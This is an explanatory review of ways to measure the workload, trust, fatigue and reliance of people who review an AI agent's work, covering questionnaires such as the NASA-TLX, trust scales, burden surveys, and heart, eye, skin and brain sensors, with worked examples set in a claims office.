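Critics object first that it is unclear what the total measures, because it mixes the demands of the task with the strain on the person. Three of the scales cover the task's demands and three cover how the person coped with them, so a score of 65 might reflect difficult files or an exhausted reviewer. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, notes that the original publication tested the index's validity but did not test statistically how the six scales group together or report how consistent the answers were.

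NASA's manual partly anticipates this objection. It accepts that people define workload differently, but argues that the sources of load differ even more from task to task, which is why people choose new weights for each kind of task. This is a reasonable defence of the weighted score, but it doesn't apply to the unweighted score that many researchers use.

The performance scale causes a further problem when the task is oversight, because reviewers who overlook errors don't know they have, like the confident programmers who missed defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A reviewer who skims the files can honestly report little effort and good performance, and the low workload score will look like evidence in the agent's favour.

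People usually fill in the TLX after a task, so their answers also depend on memory. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared the TLX with a measure taken during the task. Twenty students read short Java programs, with or without a chatbot to explain them, and then took a quiz without the chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. Slower presses suggest that the main task is taking more attention. The students' presses were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI help, but their TLX scores did not differ significantly.

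White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. That may be right, but the students filled in the TLX only after the quiz, so their ratings may mostly describe the quiz, when the gap in reaction times was 6.9%, rather than the reading, when it was 12.7%. The questionnaire was also more likely to miss a real difference, because the researchers had only six TLX forms from each student but analysed 8,048 button presses.

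Defenders can reply that such delays are a misuse of the index. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes it as a way to get estimates from people during a task or immediately afterwards. Later ratings can also work if people get help remembering. NASA's manual cites two simulation studies, one with helicopters, in which the workload ratings people gave while watching a replay correlated highly with those they had given during the task. An office could use screen recordings as the replay.

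People also use the scale differently. Suppose one reviewer rates the old agent 40 and the new one 50, while a colleague rates them 70 and 80. Both find the new agent 10 points harder. But if the first reviewer had rated only the new agent and the second only the old one, the new agent would have seemed 20 points easier. Having the same people rate both agents prevents this. NASA also has people practise on a few tasks first, so that they learn to use the scales consistently.

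*Synthetic TLX* reports that some scholars suspect use of the TLX has become something of an academic tradition. Using it out of habit is a problem when researchers don't say in advance which of its six scales a new design should affect. If the scales were independent, a design that changed nothing would still produce at least one "significant" difference about a quarter of the time. Real ratings tend to be correlated, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

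Hart defends the TLX by citing its record. Her survey of 550 studies that used or reviewed it describes it as reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences that mattered in experiments. This is good evidence that a large change in demand will usually affect the score, unless people respond to the change by checking less.

### Questionnaires about trust

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers reverse those ratings (a 2 becomes a 6) before averaging all 12.

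Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Later analyses found that the answers fall into two related groups, roughly one for trust and one for distrust, so the Army Research Laboratory (2024) re-analysed earlier data with a two-factor model. The split may mean that distrust is more than the absence of trust. It may also be a side effect of the reversed wording, which *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) could not rule out.

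Experts have also criticised how Jian and colleagues made the scale from words that people associate with trust. According to an entry in the HRI Scale Database, the team did not report how they turned the words into statements. The groups of words they used seem to match those for trust between people.

The scale nonetheless did well in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two studies, 540 people read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In some descriptions the system performed well or acted with integrity, and in others it did the opposite. Trust scores were clearly higher for the better system in all six comparisons. Trust scores, age, general willingness to trust machines and a few other factors together explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems.

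However, nobody in these studies used a system, and what people intend to do can differ from what they do. People also rated their trust and their intentions on the same form, one after the other, which probably made the two ratings agree more closely.

The same researchers made a short form for repeated use, because responding to 12 statements interrupts the work and may affect it. Two of its three statements are about confidence in the system and its reliability, and the third is "I can trust the AI assistant". In two further studies with 362 people, the short form separated good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions much as the full scale did. The three answers were so consistent (0.97 on an index where 1 is the maximum) that people were nearly answering the same question three times. The short form suits a weekly check on whether trust is changing. Its scores fell when the system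 acted unfairly, but they cannot identify unfairness as the reason because none of the three statements mentions integrity.

For reasons, an office can use a longer questionnaire that measures several components. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, usually called TiA, has 19 statements in six groups:

- how reliable and competent the system seems
- how well people understand and can predict it
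- how familiar they are with systems of this kind
- what they think of the developers' intentions
- how readily they trust automation in general
- how much they trust this system

Low scores for understanding would suggest that people need better explanations or training, and low scores for competence that the agent needs fixing. The TiA questionnaire defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, whether or not one can monitor it or intervene. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives the questionnaire 62% on its quality checklist, partly because the reviewers judged that the questionnaire's statements do not capture that definition.

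### Why trust scores can be too high

In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested the Jian scale for bias and found that the original version skews people's answers towards positive ratings.

The wording of the distrust statements could contribute, because few people would call claims software deceptive, however many mistakes it makes. Suppose a reviewer with little confidence in the agent gives all five distrust statements a 1 and all seven trust statements a 3. Reversing the distrust scores turns each 1 into a 7, so the overall average is (5 × 7 + 7 × 3) / 12, or 4.7, which is above the midpoint of 4. A manager would conclude that the reviewer has moderate trust in the agent. Reporting the two averages separately, 1 for distrust and 3 for trust, avoids this mistake.

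The order of the statements could also affect the answers. The five distrust statements come first, and denying that a system is deceptive or harmful may lead people to rate it more favourably on the rest. An office can check this by giving half of its reviewers the statements in a different order.

If the bias is about the same for both agents, it largely cancels out of the comparison when the same people rate both on the same form. The bias matters more when someone treats the score as an absolute level, for instance by reporting that staff "trust the system" because the average is above 4.

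Researchers also change the questionnaires, which makes scores hard to compare. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines how researchers use the Jian scale and warns that altering the components of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Some changes are small, such as replacing "the system" with "the AI assistant" in the short form above. But if researchers drop statements or change the number of points on the scale, a 4.7 in one study may not mean the same as a 4.7 in another.

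*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cites a review that identified 30 separate trust scales and found that researchers most often wrote their own measures, many with only one question. In *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) recorded whether researchers in 63 studies from 2023 to 2026 had included all the statements and whether they had adapted them. Readers need this information to interpret any trust score, so an office that changes a questionnaire should publish the exact form it used.

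### Surveys of the burden from AI tools

The TLX covers one task at a time, while the User Burden Scale, which Suh and colleagues published in 2016, covers the broader burden of using a technology over time. Its six dimensions are difficulty of use, physical effort, time, mental and emotional burden, privacy and money. Suh and colleagues found that people with a higher total burden were much more likely to have abandoned the technology. But they designed the scale for software in general, and it leaves out the work of writing prompts and checking an AI system's answers.

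Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed people about this kind of work. They use the term "alignment debt" for the burden on users when an AI system fits badly with their language, culture, connection or need for reliable information. Their sample was 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, whom they recruited through social media and through university and professional networks. Respondents ticked the problems they had with AI tools, and the researchers sorted the answers of 385 people into four categories:

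| Category | Example of a problem | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The tool misunderstands their accent | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Answers take too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | The tool gives wrong answers or no sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | They struggle with prompting | 14.0% |

The sample was not representative of either country. About 95% of respondents were under 35 and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for people with less education and worse connections. All 385 people had at least one kind of problem, partly because the scoring excluded 26 people who ticked only the privacy option or only "other". The survey also counts kinds of problem rather than amounts of work, so a tick for slow loading could mean a minute a week or an hour a day.

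Among people who reported epistemic problems, 91.5% checked AI answers against another source, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Bad answers probably make people check more, though checking more also uncovers more bad answers. People with infrastructural problems checked slightly less than others, but that difference could be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues suggest that checking requires a working connection, in which case a low rate of checking can be a sign of a heavy burden.

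*Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) separates two sources of strain that a general question about burden would combine. In the study, 310 participants reported mental strain from AI output, partly from the volume and density of the answers and partly from checking them repeatedly. Shorter answers might relieve the first kind of strain but not the second, so a survey should ask about each separately.

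Workplace surveys are larger but often use broader questions. The "brain fry" survey of US workers by Bedard and colleagues asked AI users whether they had ever become mentally tired because they used, interacted with or oversaw AI tools more than their minds could cope with. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% said yes. ITPro reports that the share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and around 9% in management.

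The question's wording limits what these figures can show. Because of the word "ever", one bad afternoon counts as much as months of exhaustion. The question also combines using AI with overseeing it. It attributes the fatigue to AI, so people who say yes are also agreeing that AI was responsible, even though they may not know whether it was. A marketing employee who was tired after a long week with several AI tools might have been just as tired without them.

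The consulting firm BCG (2026), which also took part in the brain fry survey, questioned 11,749 workers in 14 markets. Of the regular AI users, 41% reported increased cognitive load and 67% reported higher job satisfaction, so at least 8% reported both. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for a workload survey. Nearly half of all respondents (47%) said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) shows that the sample was split about evenly between frontline staff, managers and leaders, which gives leaders far more weight than they have in most workforces, unless BCG adjusted for it.

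All of these surveys have trouble establishing whether AI causes fatigue. Demanding jobs may bring both more AI use and more fatigue, and people who are already tired may hand more of their work to AI. Some people may also have stopped using AI because it wore them out, in which case a survey of regular users would make AI look less tiring than it is.

Repeating a survey helps to establish which change came first. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In both rounds, they said AI reduced the effort of routine coding, and they described a shift from writing code to supervising it. A second round still doesn't rule out the effect of other changes between the surveys, such as a new deadline. The claims office could get stronger evidence by choosing at random which half of its reviewers get the agent first, and surveying everyone before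 the agent is introduced and three months after.

### When to ask

When asked **during the task**, people don't have to rely on memory, and their ratings can show how the load changes. But answering interrupts the work and adds to the load. A question about trust may also remind a reviewer to be careful, which would raise the catch rate for a while. Questions should therefore be short, such as one effort rating after every twentieth file, and the office should exclude answering time from its timings.

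The best time to give the full TLX is right after the task, when people can still remember the work and the questions don't disturb it. The ratings don't show how workload rose and fell during the task. The form should specify which part of the work it covers. In the experiment by White and colleagues, a TLX form after the reading and another after the quiz would have shown whether the students noticed the extra effort while they had the chatbot. Reviewers should give their ratings before they learn how many errors they missed, because knowing this could change how they remember the work.

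At the end of the day, people can report fatigue that has built up over many files, none of which was hard on its own. But they can't reliably say how much of it came from the agent and how much from meetings, a difficult customer or a bad night's sleep. A rating at the start of the shift provides a baseline and removes some of this uncertainty. Comparing days with and without the agent removes more, if the other work is similar.

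*Synthetic TLX* proposes simulating users to predict their TLX scores before anyone has done the task. Such a forecast might help a designer discard a bad interface early. But it only estimates the likely demand of the task, so an office would still have to ask its reviewers how they are coping on a particular day.

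## Reading strain from the heart, eyes, skin and brain

Sensors can monitor reviewers throughout a shift without requiring them to answer questions. A questionnaire produces one rating for a batch of files, while a chest strap records every heartbeat during the batch, even when the reviewer is too busy to respond. Researchers hope these recordings will reveal strain before people start making mistakes.

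No sensor records strain directly, though. Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, explain that one mental state can affect several bodily signals, and several states can affect the same signal. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate, but so can anxiety or climbing the stairs, so a raised heart rate does not show that someone is thinking hard.

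### Heart rate and its variability

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Software finds each beat and measures the interval to the next. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, speed the heart up, which shortens these intervals. Parasympathetic nerves slow it down, and because they act quickly, they produce most of the variation from one beat to the next. During mental effort the parasympathetic influence usually weakens, so the heart beats faster and more evenly.

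A common index of this variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For four intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtract each interval from the next one: 10, −20 and 15.
2. Square the differences: 100, 400 and 225.
3. Average the squares: 725 / 3 = 241.7.
4. Take the square root: about 15.5 milliseconds.

Four intervals are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable measurement. If the last one had been 830 instead of 805, the result would have been 26.5. The four intervals also last only 3.2 seconds in total, which is shorter than most breaths. The heart speeds up slightly as people breathe in and slows as they breathe out, so the result would depend on which part of a breath the sample covered.

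Breathing affects longer recordings too. Slow, deep breathing usually raises RMSSD, and talking makes breathing irregular. Standing up raises the heart rate and usually lowers RMSSD. A reviewer who gets up to phone a customer can therefore show the same heart readings as someone under mental effort, even during the easiest part of the day. Caffeine can also shift heart readings, by an amount that depends on the person and how much coffee they normally drink.

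Experiments on people working with robots have given mixed results for heart rate. *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 experiments, most with between ten and twenty participants. Several found no significant difference in heart rate between the conditions they compared, such as working with a robot and working by hand, or two ways of setting the robot's speed. Others found that heart rate rose moderately with mental load.

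### Pupils and blinks

An eye tracker films the eyes under infrared light, and software uses the video to measure where a person is looking, how wide their pupils are and when they blink. Pupils widen during concentration, usually by a fraction of a millimetre, because the brain systems that raise alertness also act on the muscles of the iris.

Light has a much larger effect. Pereira and colleagues give a range of 2 to 8 millimetres for adult pupils. If the claims office switched from an agent with a dark screen to one with a white screen, its reviewers' pupils would shrink even if the new agent were harder to supervise.

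Blinks are harder to interpret because the direction of change depends on the work. People tend to blink less when they have a lot to look at, and more when they are tired or thinking hard about something that isn't in front of them. In one experiment in the review, which comes close to oversight, 16 people did farm work with a robot. When they knew it could make mistakes they would have to correct, they blinked more than when they worked by hand. In another experiment, 15 people blinked more when they did sums aloud during an assembly task, but people also blink more when they talk, so the speech may explain part of that increase.

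A claims reviewer may blink less while reading a dense file and more while puzzling over it, so the number of blinks per hour could stay the same as the files get harder.

### Skin conductance

Two electrodes on the palm or fingers measure how easily the skin conducts a small current. Sweat increases this conductance. Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a more direct sign of arousal than heart rate, which parasympathetic nerves also affect. The signal has a slowly changing level and brief rises that follow particular events by a few seconds. Both usually increase with mental effort. They also increase with stress, and the level depends on temperature, humidity, medication and fluid intake.

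Skin and heart readings can disagree about the same work. Pereira and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36 people assembled parts by hand or with a robot. Skin conductance and RMSSD, the heart measure, were both higher when they worked by hand. The higher skin conductance suggests that manual work was more demanding, but the higher RMSSD suggests that it was less demanding. An experimenter who had used only one of the two sensors would have reached a clear conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

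### Brain rhythms and blood oxygen

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp produced by large groups of brain cells. Researchers sort the signal by frequency. Theta waves, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, usually grow stronger at the front of the head when people have to hold more in mind. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, usually weaken towards the back of the head as people become more engaged. Blinks, jaw movements and electrical equipment contaminate the recording, and thick hair can keep the electrodes from making good contact.

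Theta also increases with drowsiness, according to Neubauer and colleagues, so a rise could mean that a reviewer is either working hard or drowsy. Some researchers use ratios of one rhythm to another, but they have not agreed on how to interpret them. A table in the review by Pereira and colleagues lists a high theta-to-alpha ratio as a sign of relaxation, while their text describes the same ratio rising with workload.

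EEG can also detect a brief response within a fraction of a second of a person encountering an error. In an experiment with 24 people and a robot, this response weakened as mental workload increased. The researchers took this to mean that people under heavier load were less aware of errors. If that holds for other kinds of work, an overloaded reviewer might miss errors without feeling that they had checked less carefully.

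Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to estimate blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain. Active brain tissue receives more fresh blood, so haemoglobin that carries oxygen usually increases and haemoglobin without oxygen decreases. This response takes several seconds. The light also passes through the scalp, where blood flow changes for other reasons. Extra sensors placed very close to the light source measure mainly the scalp, so researchers can subtract the scalp's contribution.

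Even a clean fNIRS reading can have more than one explanation. In one of the reviewed experiments, 15 people had less oxygenated blood at the front of the brain when they worked with a robot than when they worked alone or with another person. The experimenters suggested that the robot had reduced their mental workload. The participants may also have been paying less attention, which would be a bad sign if they had been supervising the robot.

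### From a recording to a comparison

If the claims office wants to know whether a new agent puts more strain on its reviewers than the old one, it needs a baseline for each reviewer. A resting baseline is simple to take, but the difference between resting and working also includes the effects of typing, sitting upright and looking at a bright screen. An easy task at the same desk, such as clicking through simple files, involves all three, so it gives a better comparison.

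Signals also drift during a session. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, found that people's pupils shrank by about 0.01 millimetres for every nine minutes they spent on a monitoring task. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, smartwatch readings mostly showed people settling down. If every reviewer used the old agent in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, drift could be mistaken for a difference between the agents. Half of the reviewers should therefore start with the new agent, and the office should repeat the baseline measurement at the end.

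Pütz and colleagues asked participants to avoid caffeine and nicotine for 4 hours and alcohol for 12, and they kept the lighting constant. An office can't forbid coffee for months, but it can ask people to keep to their usual habits on test days and note when they drink coffee.

The office then has to match the recording to a log of what the person was doing. The sensor and the claims software have separate clocks, so if they are two minutes apart and each file takes two minutes, the office will assign every reading to the wrong file. Marking the same moment on both devices at the start and end of a session reveals the gap. The log should include phone calls, breaks and walks to the printer, because these can change the readings more than any file does.

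The next step is to remove false readings, or artefacts. If the software misses one beat in the RMSSD example, it merges the intervals of 810 and 790 milliseconds into one of 1,600, and the result rises from 15.5 to about 798. Even in a five-minute recording, a single missed beat would raise the RMSSD from 15.5 to about 60.

Eye trackers lose the pupil whenever a person blinks. Pütz and colleagues discarded diameters below 1.5 or above 9 millimetres, trimmed the edges of longer gaps, filled in gaps only if they lasted a quarter of a second or less, and required usable data for at least 70% of each block. Such rules are necessary, but they can bias the results because a drowsy reviewer whose eyes keep closing will fail the 70% rule more often than an alert one. The office should therefore report how much data it dropped and from whom.

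The measurement window depends on the signal. Pupils and skin respond within seconds, but a dependable estimate of heart rate variability needs several minutes of data. An office whose files take two minutes each can't calculate a dependable RMSSD, a measure of that variability, for a single file. It could group files of similar difficulty into longer blocks, but an average over the block may hide one minute of overload.

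Finally, the office should compare each person's readings with their own baseline. In the experiment by Pütz and colleagues, stable differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation in pupil size, while time, reward and task difficulty together accounted for about 3%. If one reviewer's heart rate rises from 62 to 68 beats per minute and another's from 80 to 82, the second has the higher rate but the smaller increase. But if the first reviewer's baseline readings typically vary by 3 beats and the second's by 1, both rates have risen by twice their usual variation.

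### Airline pilots at four levels of difficulty

Few experiments have compared as many sensors on the same people as the one in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and the German Air Force recorded 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. They had recruited 16 but excluded two who were too sleepy at the start.

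The pilots corrected the aircraft's altitude when it drifted and set its heading to match spoken commands. At the easiest level, they entered each heading as they heard it. At the three harder levels, they entered the heading from one, two or three commands earlier, so they had to remember more numbers while the flying task stayed the same. Each pilot flew two blocks of about five minutes at every level, in mixed order, and rated the workload after each block.

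Four levels make six pairs, and a good measure should distinguish both levels in every pair:

| Measure | Pairs of levels it distinguished |
|---|---|
| Pilots' own workload rating | 6 of 6 |
| Haemoglobin without oxygen, left front of the brain | 5 |
| Heart rate | 4 |
| Theta waves, middle of the forehead | 3 |
| Accuracy in setting the heading | 3 |
| Skin conductance | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 1 |
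| RMSSD | 0 |
| Alpha waves, back of the head | 0 |
| Where the pilots looked | 0 |

Asking the pilots a single question was the best measure of difficulty. The pilots knew which level they were flying, so their ratings may have followed the levels more neatly than their experience did. Even so, an office that can interrupt people every few minutes would learn more about how difficult their work is by asking them than by using any of these sensors.

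The ranking of the three best sensors is less meaningful than it looks. Researchers who make many comparisons apply a stricter standard to each one to avoid findings produced by chance alone, but Hamann and colleagues used a milder version of this correction for blood oxygen than for the other signals. With the milder version, their published results for heart rate and theta waves would also give five pairs each. In this experiment, an ECG with three electrodes did about as well as a cap full of sensors.

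Heart rate rose by about 8 beats a minute on average from the easiest level to the hardest. The published figures imply that the change had a standard deviation of about 9 beats across pilots, so some pilots' heart rates probably rose very little or fell. An alarm triggered by a rise of 8 beats would miss those pilots.

The sensors may also have interfered with one another. Oxygenated haemoglobin on the right side of the brain distinguished the second-easiest level from the other three but not the easiest from the hardest, a pattern that makes little sense for a measure of workload. Hamann and colleagues suspect that the signal was contaminated, possibly by infrared light from the eye-tracking glasses. They attribute the flat alpha result to constant switching between the two tasks, which a person supervising several AI agents would also have to do.

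The experiment had only 14 pilots, so it could easily have missed small effects. The pilots also reported only moderately high workload, so the signals that showed no effect here might respond to overload.

### Combining heart and eye signals

Guan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Assessment of Pilot Cognitive Workload Using ECG and Eye-Tracking Features*, tested whether ECG and eye tracking together could identify how difficult a flight was. Thirty male trainee pilots flew a simulated fighter aircraft. The easy task was a level cruise in clear weather, the medium one was a standard circuit around an airfield, and the hard one was the same circuit in cloud with a strong crosswind. Each trainee flew every task three times, for ten minutes each time.

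As the flights became harder, the trainees' heart rate rose, their RMSSD fell, their pupils widened and they blinked less. A computer model used these and other features to sort one-minute stretches of data into easy, medium and hard. It was right 89% of the time with heart data alone and 96% with heart and eye data together. The best model that used only eye data reached 71%. Guessing would give about 33%.

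The 96% probably overstates how well such a system would perform in use. Each one-minute stretch overlapped its neighbour by half, and Guan and colleagues do not report keeping each trainee's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. A model trained on a trainee's heartbeat from 10:00 to 10:01 could therefore have been tested on the stretch from 10:00:30 to 10:01:30, half of which was in its training data. A simple model scored only 41% on the same heart data, which suggests that the better ones may have relied partly on recognising individual flights. A separate test would be needed to show whether they work on a new person.

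Pilots also have to move the controls more to hold a circuit in a crosswind than to cruise, and cloud changes the brightness of the screen. These differences, rather than mental effort, may have caused some of the rise in heart rate and pupil size. Hamann and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing only what the pilots had to remember.

### When people do not try harder

The task in the experiment by Pütz and colleagues is closer to watching an automated system. Fifty people monitored a screen of 15 gauges for ten blocks of nine minutes and clicked a button whenever a gauge reached its limit. Easy blocks alternated with hard ones, in which the gauges moved faster and less predictably. Before the last two blocks, participants learned they could earn a €5 bonus for quick responses.

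Pütz and colleagues estimate that people initially took about twice as long to respond in the hard blocks as in the easy ones. Yet pupil size, heart rate, RMSSD and people's ratings of effort and fatigue did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that participants slowed down instead of putting in more effort to meet the higher demand. Similarly, if an AI agent's errors became harder to spot in a claims office, reviewers could miss more of them without any change in the sensor readings.

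The results suggest that sensors respond to the effort people make and not to the difficulty of the task itself. The three experiments fit this pattern when we compare what happened as the work became harder:

| | Hamann and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Pütz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload or effort ratings | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Heart rate | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
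| RMSSD | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |
| Pupil size | Not analysed | Rose | No clear change |

As the session went on, people's pupils shrank and they reported being less engaged, but they rated the task as more effortful. The bonus reversed all three changes. Pupils widened by about 0.12 millimetres, engagement rose by 26 points out of 100, and the task felt less effortful. Wider pupils therefore went with people putting in more effort, which a questionnaire about how effortful the work felt does not measure.

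Over the whole experiment, people responded faster when their pupils were wider. This link came almost entirely from the blocks with the bonus. In the first eight blocks, pupil size did not significantly improve predictions of response time. In the hard blocks among those eight, wider pupils went with slightly slower responses. An alarm that treated small pupils as a sign of poor monitoring would have been little use for the first 72 minutes.

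RMSSD was even harder to interpret. It rose over time, as expected from studies of fatigue, but it rose further when the bonus made people try harder, although effort should lower it. The bonus always came at the end, so Pütz and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of time. They also lost five people's heart data to transmission errors. They removed 23 of the 500 blocks because participants had missed too many alarms, so we can learn little from the results about people who had almost stopped watching.

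None of these three experiments involved an AI system that gives advice. *Estimate the Cognitive Load Using Electrocardiographic Measure* (2025), a filmed laboratory protocol, applies heart measurements to a task that people do with AI at several levels of difficulty. Its findings suggest that people change how they make decisions as the task gets harder, and that their mental load changes accordingly. This makes heart data harder to interpret. If reviewers start accepting an agent's advice on the hardest files because working them out takes too long, their heart rate could fall on the files where oversight is weakest. The office would need to record reviewers' decisions as well as their heart rates to notice this.

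### Telling effort from stress, boredom and exertion

Several states other than mental effort can change the same signals, so the office needs further evidence to tell them apart. The directions below are typical and don't hold for everyone:

| State | Heart rate | Skin conductance | Pupils | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Higher | Higher | Wider | Frontal brain signals change with difficulty while movement stays the same |
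| Stress | Higher | Higher | Wider | The readings stay high on easy files, and the person reports feeling tense |
| Boredom or drowsiness | Lower | Lower | Narrower | Long eye closures, slow responses |
| Physical exertion | Higher | Higher | Often wider | A movement sensor, or a log of walking and lifting |

Physical exertion is the easiest to rule out, because a cheap movement sensor can detect it. If a reviewer's heart rate rises by 15 beats per minute while the sensor shows them walking, the office can discard those minutes. Hamann and colleagues caution that their heart results may not apply in cockpits where the pilot is also under physical stress.

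Stress is much harder to separate from effort. Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size all respond to arousal, whether it comes from a difficult file or an angry manager. Frontal theta waves and blood oxygen at the front of the brain are more closely linked to holding information in mind, so they are better candidates for measuring effort, though emotion can affect them too. In an office, it is more practical to vary the difficulty of the files and ask people how they feel. Readings that rise and fall with the difficulty point to effort, while readings that stay high all afternoon suggest another cause, such as stress.

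Low arousal has several causes as well. Neubauer and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, which follows long periods of demanding work, from passive fatigue, which comes from monotonous work such as watching automation. Both worsen performance, but they need different remedies, as do ISO's mental fatigue and monotony. What the person did during the shift is often the best guide to which type they have. Active fatigue is more likely after two hours of difficult appeals, and passive fatigue after two hours of clicking "approve".

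Narrow pupils can also mean that the work is easy, so it helps to compare pupil size with the difficulty of the task. One would expect a competent reviewer with capacity to spare to have narrow pupils during simple files. If they stay narrow during files that usually take careful reading, there is reason to check whether the reviewer is still reading them.

### The nuisance of wearing sensors

Hamann and colleagues fitted each pilot with 26 EEG electrodes, 8 light sources and 7 light detectors on the head, eye-tracking glasses, chest electrodes, a breathing strap, a blood pressure cuff and sensors on the left hand. That much equipment would be impractical for everyday work such as reviewing insurance claims. Buchner (2022), in *Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, notes that bodily sensors are unobtrusive in that they don't interrupt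 the work, but can be uncomfortable to wear.

Fitting the sensors also takes time. A reviewer who spends ten minutes a day putting them on and checking that they work would lose about 2% of an eight-hour shift. An office that monitors people permanently should count those minutes as part of the human-side load. Reviewers may also find it stressful to know that their employer is recording their heartbeat, and there are legal limits on such recording.

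A sensor is therefore worth wearing only if it adds to what the office can learn without it. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Colorado started with the data that were easiest to collect. They had 15 people each make 12 short attempts to dock a simulated spacecraft. Participants pressed a button in response to a light when they had attention to spare, and the researchers used the time the light stayed on as a sign of how busy they were. After each attempt, participants rated their workload on a ten-point version of the Bedford scale.

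The researchers then predicted the ratings of people whose data the model had not used:

| Information in the model | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the light | 24% | 56% |
| The above, plus task difficulty, joystick movements and tracking errors | 27% | 71% |
| The above, plus background such as sleep and reaction speed | 37% | 75% |

The 75% figure is less precise than it sounds, because being within one point allows up to three of the ten possible answers. But most of the improvement came from information a computer can log by itself. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and heart, skin and breathing sensors throughout, but these models used none of those signals.

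Buchner combined people's actions with bodily signals, using data from the same 15 people. The combined models performed better than models with only one kind of information. Buchner also found that a single set of signals could be used to estimate both workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Choosing signals for both at once produced simpler models than choosing them separately, which could reduce the number of sensors people have to wear. Because the study had only 15 people and many possible signals, the ones selected might not work as well for another group.

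Buchner, Kintz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Physiological Signal Utility and Sensor Burden in Estimating Trust, Situation Awareness*, weigh each signal's usefulness against the burden of its sensor. The claims office could do the same in a short trial by predicting reviewers' workload ratings from its ordinary logs, then adding one sensor at a time, starting with the least bothersome, until the predictions no longer improved enough to justify another. If predictions from logs alone came within one point of the reviewers' ratings 71% of the time, a chest strap that raised this to 73% would probably not be worth wearing, but one that raised it to 90% might be.

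The office can't keep collecting ratings to adjust a permanent system. In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, Richardson, Kintz and colleagues aim for models that run while people work and need no background information about them. Reviewers would then not have to answer questions about sleep and experience, although in the earlier Colorado study, answers to such questions raised the share of exactly right predictions from 27% to 37%.

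## Inferring trust from behaviour and bodily signals

An office can record what reviewers do with an AI agent's advice without using surveys or sensors. Researchers often treat these records as evidence of trust, but reviewers may also rely on the advice for other reasons. A reviewer who follows most of the advice may also be following it when it is wrong.

### Measures of reliance

The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final decisions that match the system's. If a claims reviewer agrees with the agent on 180 of 200 files, the agreement fraction is 90%. But the reviewer might have reached most of those decisions without the agent. The switch fraction therefore covers only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the system, and measures how often they changed to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both.

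To calculate a switch fraction, the office has to know what reviewers would have decided alone, so reviewers must record an answer before they see the agent's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI advice, 20 of which used some version of this procedure. However, answering first changes the work. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses it as one of three techniques for making people think harder about AI advice, so reviewers who normally see the agent's decision first may judge it better during the measurement than on an ordinary day.

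When the advice is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice. Suppose a reviewer estimates that a repair will cost 100 euros, the agent suggests 140, and the reviewer settles on 130:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the advice is 140, a reviewer who started at 138 and settled on 144 would score 3, and one who started at 140 would have no score, because the formula would divide by zero. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from reviewers who all moved halfway towards the advice or from a group in which half ignored it and half adopted it completely.

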